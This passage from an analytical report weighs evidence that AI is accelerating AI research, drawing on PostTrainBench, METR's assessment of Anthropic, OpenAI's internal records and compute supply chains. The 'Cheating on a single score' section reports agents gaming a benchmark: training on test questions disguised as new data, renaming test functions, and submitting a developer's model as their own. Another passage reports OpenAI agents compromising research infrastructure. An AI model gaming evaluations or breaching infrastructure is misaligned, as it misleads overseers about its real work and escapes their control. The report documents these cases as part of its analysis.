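The results only partly fit the idea that AI makes faster progress where success is easy to check. Agents do best at function calling, which requires a command in exactly the right form, and are far behind in creative writing, where another AI model judges the results. But they are also far behind in competition mathematics, where answers are just as easy to check as function calls. An agent can tell from a score whether an experiment worked, but it still needs to find a way to train the model in the skill, and ten hours on one chip may be too little to find and apply one.

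The comparison with developers is unfair to both sides. Developers' post-training can take thousands of hours of chip time, so it is impressive that agents beat it at anything. But developers were trying to make one model that could hold a conversation, write code, work in many languages and behave safely, while the agent had to improve only one score. PostTrainBench does not check whether the model got worse at everything else, so it leaves out the trade-offs that Lambert considers the hardest part of post-training. The NanoGPT contest has the same limitation.

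### Poor research habits

Some of the agents' difficulties come from how they go about research. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers. The agents wrote up to ten versions of a training program but rarely tried a different approach. In *TrainExplorer*, Claude Code running GLM-5.2 switched strategy only 9.5% of the time. Agents also tended to change several things in one experiment, which made it impossible to tell which change had helped.

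Before it starts, TrainExplorer draws up a list of possible strategies from more than 300 research papers, and it then changes one component at a time. With the same underlying model, it scored seven points higher than Claude Code and switched strategy 37.5% of the time. In a test on the smallest model, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 when its designers removed the planning stage, and to 34.2 when they allowed several changes at once.

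Agents can also learn these habits through training. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, recorded frontier models working on post-training tasks based largely on published research. Even these models often tried one training recipe after another without checking what the trained model got wrong. Gao and colleagues gave them extra guidance, discarded sessions that still showed bad habits or brought no improvement, and trained two smaller models on the rest. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 under similar conditions.

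This result counts against the view that AI cannot acquire experimental judgement. However, people designed the guidance and decided what counted as a bad habit, and the smaller models were imitating stronger ones. A self-improvement loop would need a model to become a better researcher than its teachers, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether the same process could achieve that.

### Cheating on a single score

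An agent rewarded for one number may find a way to raise it without improving the model. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for this, and it flagged 23 cases among five agents. The most common method was to train on the test questions, which some agents disguised as new examples. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, stopped training after repeated failures and submitted the developer's finished model instead.

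Opus 4.6 had the best average score and also the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one, it renamed functions in the test problems so that they would look different. Runs that the judge flagged received the untrained model's score, so they did not raise the published results, but the judge may have missed some cheating.

This would be another source of delay for an AI company. A research manager who receives a thousand promising results has to find out which are real before building on them, and as agents get better at research, they may also get better at hiding shortcuts. Stronger automatic checks could do much of this work, but only if the company knows what to check for.

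### From short tasks to a research programme

PostTrainBench covers one small project that ends after ten hours, whereas a company's research programme lasts for months and has to divide limited chips between competing ideas. When Rank and colleagues doubled the time limit, the extra time did not help because agents often stopped before ten hours had passed. Agents have since become more persistent, as the NanoGPT run of almost nine days shows, but that run still had a fixed goal.

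Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and rarely test how well AI comes up with research ideas or chooses between them. They cite one early experiment in which AI predicted which of two ideas would perform better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. This is encouraging for automation, but a research leader also has to think of the ideas and decide how much computing power to risk on them.

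Since no single test covers all of this, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies combine benchmarks with trials, surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. Time records would be especially useful for finding where work slows down. If AI halved the hours researchers spent writing code but doubled the hours they spent checking it, a benchmark would show only that AI had become better at coding.

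## Measurements of AI-driven acceleration inside AI companies

Only AI companies have time records of this kind, along with the compute logs and unreleased models that would show how fast a whole research programme is moving. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of this material, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published their own figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but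 Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the estimate as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

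The public case for the estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the current trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Different choices give results from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons why this figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

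Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace. Mythos is Anthropic's largest family of models, so a single jump might reflect a bigger training run more than faster research. METR rejects the jump-only explanation, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

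### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR could check this because it had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training, but outsiders cannot repeat the check. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the gain (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

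In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic may instead have got a boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did a year earlier. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did the same, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024.

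This explanation would also partly account for the lower figure of 1.4. If OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, the earlier rate for all developers would have been faster than Anthropic's, so the later rise would look smaller.

METR's claim is compatible with part of this, since it is about why progress is still fast, not why it first sped up. But OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024, so a change in training methods can apparently sustain a higher pace for a long time. The public scores are consistent with both explanations. A second doubling at Anthropic would be harder to attribute to the late arrival of reasoning models.

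### What METR says about bottlenecks

According to Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reports the same conclusion and adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

This is some of the best evidence against an imminent stall, but METR observed only one company and looks ahead only one year. That is long enough for roughly four three-month training runs, so a severe shortage of experimental compute might well show up, but a limit that takes several years to develop might not. Existing frictions could also grow without contradicting the finding, as long as they do not cancel the acceleration within the year.

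Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR examined data, experiments and human review and found each manageable, or just saw no sign of trouble.

The redactions also affect most of the rest of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can argue about the slope of the AECI scores, as dprkay and nostalgebraist do, but they have to trust METR on compute and the role of AI.

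The hidden evidence is not conclusive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to combine it. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. In METR's favour, its staff do not seem to have been trying to find this result. Mowshowitz says the team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

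### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had made its own estimate in August. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold if it sees capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

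In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, although the gain was already significant (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

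In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

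The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for whether the feedback loop sustains itself. It is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and a single figure for today's pace does not show how the pace will change. The episode matters more as a warning about relying on companies' public summaries, which can omit uncertainty that their own staff recognise.

### What the companies count

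Anthropic's other figures mostly describe how much work Claude does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

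Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save four years of an engineer's time.

Claude also needs less help than it used to. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completes the task without corrections, but another copy of Claude judges this.

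In research, AI models produce the largest gains when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is an example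 of the problem with small experiments described earlier.

Evidence on research judgement is more limited. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked various models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor choice, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. But the increase is relevant to the claim that judgement will remain a barrier.

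OpenAI's records show a similar growth in AI labour. Until June 2026, its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth.

These hours measure how much AI labour OpenAI uses, not how much that labour achieves. Agents still need help on longer tasks. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown substantially. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because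 the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and compute may become a more important limit.

There is clearer evidence that agents have removed one bottleneck, getting help with failed experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and the questions apparently did not move to another channel run by people.

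OpenAI also recorded delays caused by security concerns, which most growth models leave out. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra models because they might be able to carry out cyberattacks.

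In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the second restriction. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2%. Security problems can delay work on the most advanced models, but chips can be reassigned easily enough to keep most other research going. It is unknown how much the delay slowed OpenAI's overall progress.

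### Eight times the code and twice the progress

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and METR's twofold acceleration cover different periods, so their ratio is only a rough measure of friction. The gap is still large, and several steps between writing code and producing a better model could explain it.

First, models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms, and METR does not attribute the acceleration to faster growth in compute. If algorithms and compute each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in algorithms.

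Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much effective labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI must provide ever more help to maintain the higher pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI is now making researchers about ten times as productive, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a roughly tenfold gain by Claude Opus 4.8 would have been enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

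The agreement between Cotra's guess and the staff's reports is only weak evidence that either is accurate. Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic thought the fourfold gain reported in its March 2026 survey of 130 research employees was somewhat too high. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR said the staff survey cited in that report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

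Faster coding alone does not explain the eightfold increase in code output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, modelled what the increase implies about researchers' productivity. A reader of his post gave the example of researchers who used to spend half their time on work other than coding. By Amdahl's law, if each project still needs the same coding and other work, they can finish at most twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code, however fast coding becomes.

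Faster coding on the same projects therefore can't fully explain an eightfold increase. Either AI has also sped up the other work, or engineers now write more code for each useful result. The second is probably part of the explanation, as Claude's 800 fixes suggest. Another reader of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before, because each test took less effort, but finding good ones about as often. In that case, much of the additional code goes into ideas that fail.

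The gap between code and progress is consistent with substantial friction, but it does not show whether the friction will stop the loop. That depends partly on how well labour can substitute for experimental compute. The table extends Cotra's calculation to other elasticities of substitution, assuming that algorithms and compute each used to supply half of the progress. It does not account for ideas becoming harder to find, so the true labour requirements would be higher.

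| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed for twice the old pace | Labour needed for four times the old pace | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 49 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 12 times | 177 times | 16.5 times |
| 0.71 | 22 times | Impossible | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 1.5 times |

If METR is right that progress has doubled mainly because of AI, an elasticity as low as 0.5 is hard to defend, though it would still be compatible with METR's lower estimate of 1.4. A doubled pace is compatible with a ceiling not far above it, as in the row for 0.71. Even with an elasticity of 1, doubling the pace again would take more than five times as much labour as the first doubling did. AI companies can increase their effective labour very quickly, so another doubling may still be possible, but a company that is already accelerating could be fairly close to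 its limit.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has an advantage over these indicators because it measures models directly, not the work that goes into them. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values from OpenAI's record. The table shows them converted into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token.

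| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The improvement seems small, but the models' abilities changed greatly with it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. However, as Yudkowsky pointed out when OpenAI published the figures, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

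METR (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham) considers the sevenfold acceleration since February 2026 very striking. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes more compute than the last.

The comparison makes the acceleration look larger because progress before 2026 was uneven. Most of the fall in loss between 2022 and 2025 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was little better than GPT-4. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate of 0.156 a year is roughly three times this average, not seven.

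The timing is consistent with gw's view that OpenAI was mostly catching up on pretraining. The acceleration began at about the same time as a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed about five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply existing research and train on a larger scale. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

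Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The change could distort comparisons with the earliest models, but it came too early to explain an acceleration that started in 2026.

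Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, but says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

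Loss measures how well a model predicts each token of an existing text, and OpenAI says that letting a model reason first does not reduce it. Finished models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mainly from using those tokens better, which loss does not capture. If OpenAI's recent progress has come more from better prediction, loss could fall much faster while overall ability improved at about the same rate as before.

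The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence that AI progress as a whole has sped up sevenfold, or that AI caused the change. It does count against the idea that pretraining had permanently plateaued. OpenAI could help distinguish between the explanations by publishing the compute it used for each model. If loss fell mainly because OpenAI trained at a larger scale, compute should have risen sharply at the same time. If loss fell mainly because of better algorithms, newer models should reach a lower loss with the same compute, and OpenAI could then check its research records to see how much AI had contributed to finding those algorithms.

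## Chips, power and real-world testing

OpenAI and Anthropic made these gains while their supply of chips was growing several-fold a year. That supply depends on factories, power plants and building sites, which are better documented in public records than AI research is. Permits, company accounts and satellite photographs show roughly when a project began and when it started operating.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

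Engineers usually need two years or more to design a new AI chip. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps that take several months. Packaging joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long an AI company has to wait for more computing power. The more it wants, the further back in this supply chain it has to go.

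| What the company needs | Total spending on compute at which this matters | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| New equipment in an existing fab | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
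| A new leading-edge fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Chip packaging and grid connections can add further delays. In 2023, the chairman of the chipmaker TSMC said a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting the supply of AI chips and would last about a year and a half. In 2024, the utility that serves northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Some developers now avoid this wait by generating their own power from gas.

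Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and, at its growth rate then, would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would move that date to about 2035. The delay comes partly from investors, who want to see a return on one stage before they pay for the next. Technologik quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue arrived a year late.

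OpenAI's growth has not slowed yet. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Lead times also vary widely between builders. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, completed its first Colossus data centre in Tennessee, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take up to two years. xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory, and it bought chips that were already in production, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build a chip factory.

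xAI's second site, Colossus 2, is far larger than its first. Epoch AI measures the computing power of the largest data centres in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Colossus 2 had none in February 2025. It had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October, about 560,000 by April 2026, and about 1.1 million by November. It is now the largest AI data centre in the world.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later. Two more were running by August 2026. The buildings have taken an average of about two years to go from the start of shell construction to full operation.

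Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. The method is imprecise, and their range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents is between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's computing power.

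Construction and electricity cannot account for most of this gap. China has abundant energy, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) cites a building pace of 100 megawatts in 12 months. Horinger's three working AI buildings together use 170 megawatts. Huawei lacks good chips because US export controls keep it from the best manufacturing technology. Nvidia's recent chips each do the work of about three of Huawei's.

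Huawei also can't make many more of its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Chinese memory makers should narrow that gap to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Huawei would therefore still be limited by its chips' computing power if it solved the memory shortage. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

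### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is faster than the 2.25-fold a year that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected for March 2025 to December 2027. People who expected physical constraints to hold AI back by now have mostly been wrong.

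Growth in AI computing capacity may be slowing. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock of computing power must eventually fall to about 2.5-fold a year.

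Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

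The size of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects none to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites more than three times as large should then open within a few months of each other. One is Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI now expects to be running at that scale by the start of 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the cluster in late 2029 or 2030, though the two dates may refer to different phases.

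AI companies can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued and Anthropic matched OpenAI's, the two companies' combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years.

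From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop suddenly, because a constant budget would still add chips for years and companies could do research with the chips they had.

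### Memory, money and voters in late 2026

Memory is the clearest shortage today. Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce and pushed up the prices of phones and computers. Phone and computer makers have borne much of the cost so far, because AI companies can outbid them. Once there is no more memory to bid away from other buyers, AI's supply will depend on new memory factories.

Money may be a tighter limit than memory. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The main reasons were slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies and a shortage of financing. Epoch AI had predicted something similar about cautious investors.

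Even in the lower forecast, spending rises by about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power bought each year would grow by a little over 40%. That is far below the recent 2.5-fold a year, but the world would still have many more chips each year.

SemiAnalysis also allowed for regulatory setbacks and for a delay to 5.8 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity, about a tenth of the country's total at the end of 2026. Public opposition could add to both. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in another, so these votes probably raise costs and cause delays more than they reduce total capacity. They would matter more if states adopted similar rules.

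### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower growth would mean for METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, it follows that:

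growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Models within a family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, one straight-line slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

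Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, the model projects that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2029, a milestone due at the start of 2030 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2035 arrives six years late.

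The forecast assumes that neither human nor AI research labour limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. METR's later assessment of Anthropic counts against that assumption. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast without a matching acceleration in training compute, compute growth alone no longer determines the pace. The forecast is still useful as an estimate of how much progress would be lost to a slowdown if AI contributed little to research.

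### When the physical limits matter

A software loop could run for a while without new factories, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately. The company's stock of chips could also keep growing during that time, through projects that were under way before the loop began. If the stock kept tripling every year, a six-month software explosion would end with about 70% more chips than it started with.

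A loop that depends on better hardware is slower, and the delay depends on the improvement. If AI designed a better chip that existing fabs could make, the first large batches might be running within about a year. If the chip needed a new kind of fab, or many more fabs, each round would take several years. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to prevent a software explosion from starting. They matter most if software gains start to run out and further progress needs more chips.

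Even without new chips, AI could get more work from existing ones. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, conservatively estimates that software improvements cut the computing power needed to run trained models about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could do 27 times as much work. The gain might be smaller because more capable models may need more computing power to run.

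Companies can also buy or rent chips from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, without building anything. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting every other AI chip in the world would have given it only seven to ten times as much compute, and it would have faced stiff competition for those chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

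AI could also shorten the lead times themselves. It has already improved circuits in production chips, and better simulations might catch design faults before manufacture, though they will not catch all of them. Nvidia's engineers had excellent simulation tools, but in 2024 the company had to revise its Blackwell chip after production began because too few of the chips worked.

Construction may have more room to speed up, as the first Colossus showed. Epoch AI suggests that robots might help build data centres, that AI might plan projects better, and that developers could apply for permits before they have the money. But Epoch AI calls the effects of automation very speculative and still expects lead times to grow. Some steps also take a minimum amount of time. For example, engineers conventionally wait 28 days to test whether concrete has reached its design strength.

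### Knowledge that only the world can supply

Séb Krier of Technologik imagines a person asking an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system needs more compute, so it pays a second system to build a data centre, which pays a third to mine the metals, which pays a fourth to build a reactor. This economy could grow very fast without waiting for human customers, but the cure would still have to be tested in people.

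Drug trials show how long real-world testing can take. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has been testing it in people for years. Before approval, a drug like this normally has to pass a Phase 3 trial. This last and largest stage of testing often takes several years by itself.

A more intelligent system could not shorten trials of treatments for lung scarring much, because the disease worsens slowly and doctors have to follow treated and untreated patients until a difference appears. They also need enough patients to detect uncommon side effects. AI might find patients sooner or identify an early sign in the blood that predicts how the disease will develop, but researchers would first have to show that the sign was reliable, which also takes trials.

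AI could still greatly increase the number of successful drugs. Suppose AI chooses candidates so well that five in ten drugs entering trials are approved, instead of one in ten. Patients would get five times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would take as long to test as before.

Chan and colleagues give an example in which such delays are dangerous. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. They also think that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

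Automated laboratories are an intermediate case. Suppose a biologist spends a day preparing an experiment on cells and then waits three days for them to grow. A robot that prepares the cells in minutes shortens the cycle only from four days to three. But it might run 500 experiments at once, so the laboratory could learn far more in each cycle. As in AI research, the gain is largest for problems that researchers can divide into many separate tests.

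Robotics is similar. Robots can practise in simulation, and a fleet of 1,000 that share what they learn may gather as much data in a day as one robot would in almost three years. But someone has to build the fleet first, and a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements it is based on.

Most AI research does not need real-world tests, because a company can train and evaluate a new model inside a data centre. Such tests would mostly slow AI's effects on medicine, manufacturing and other fields. They would slow self-improvement mainly where it depends on something physical, such as a new material for chips.

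Some delays in chips, power and testing result from people's choices. Governments impose export controls and decide how much evidence a drug needs, voters reject data centres, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks over security. People can lift or extend these delays at short notice, but they can't decide to make a patient's lungs scar faster or to finish a half-built fab overnight.

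## How takeoff-speed forecasts treat these obstacles

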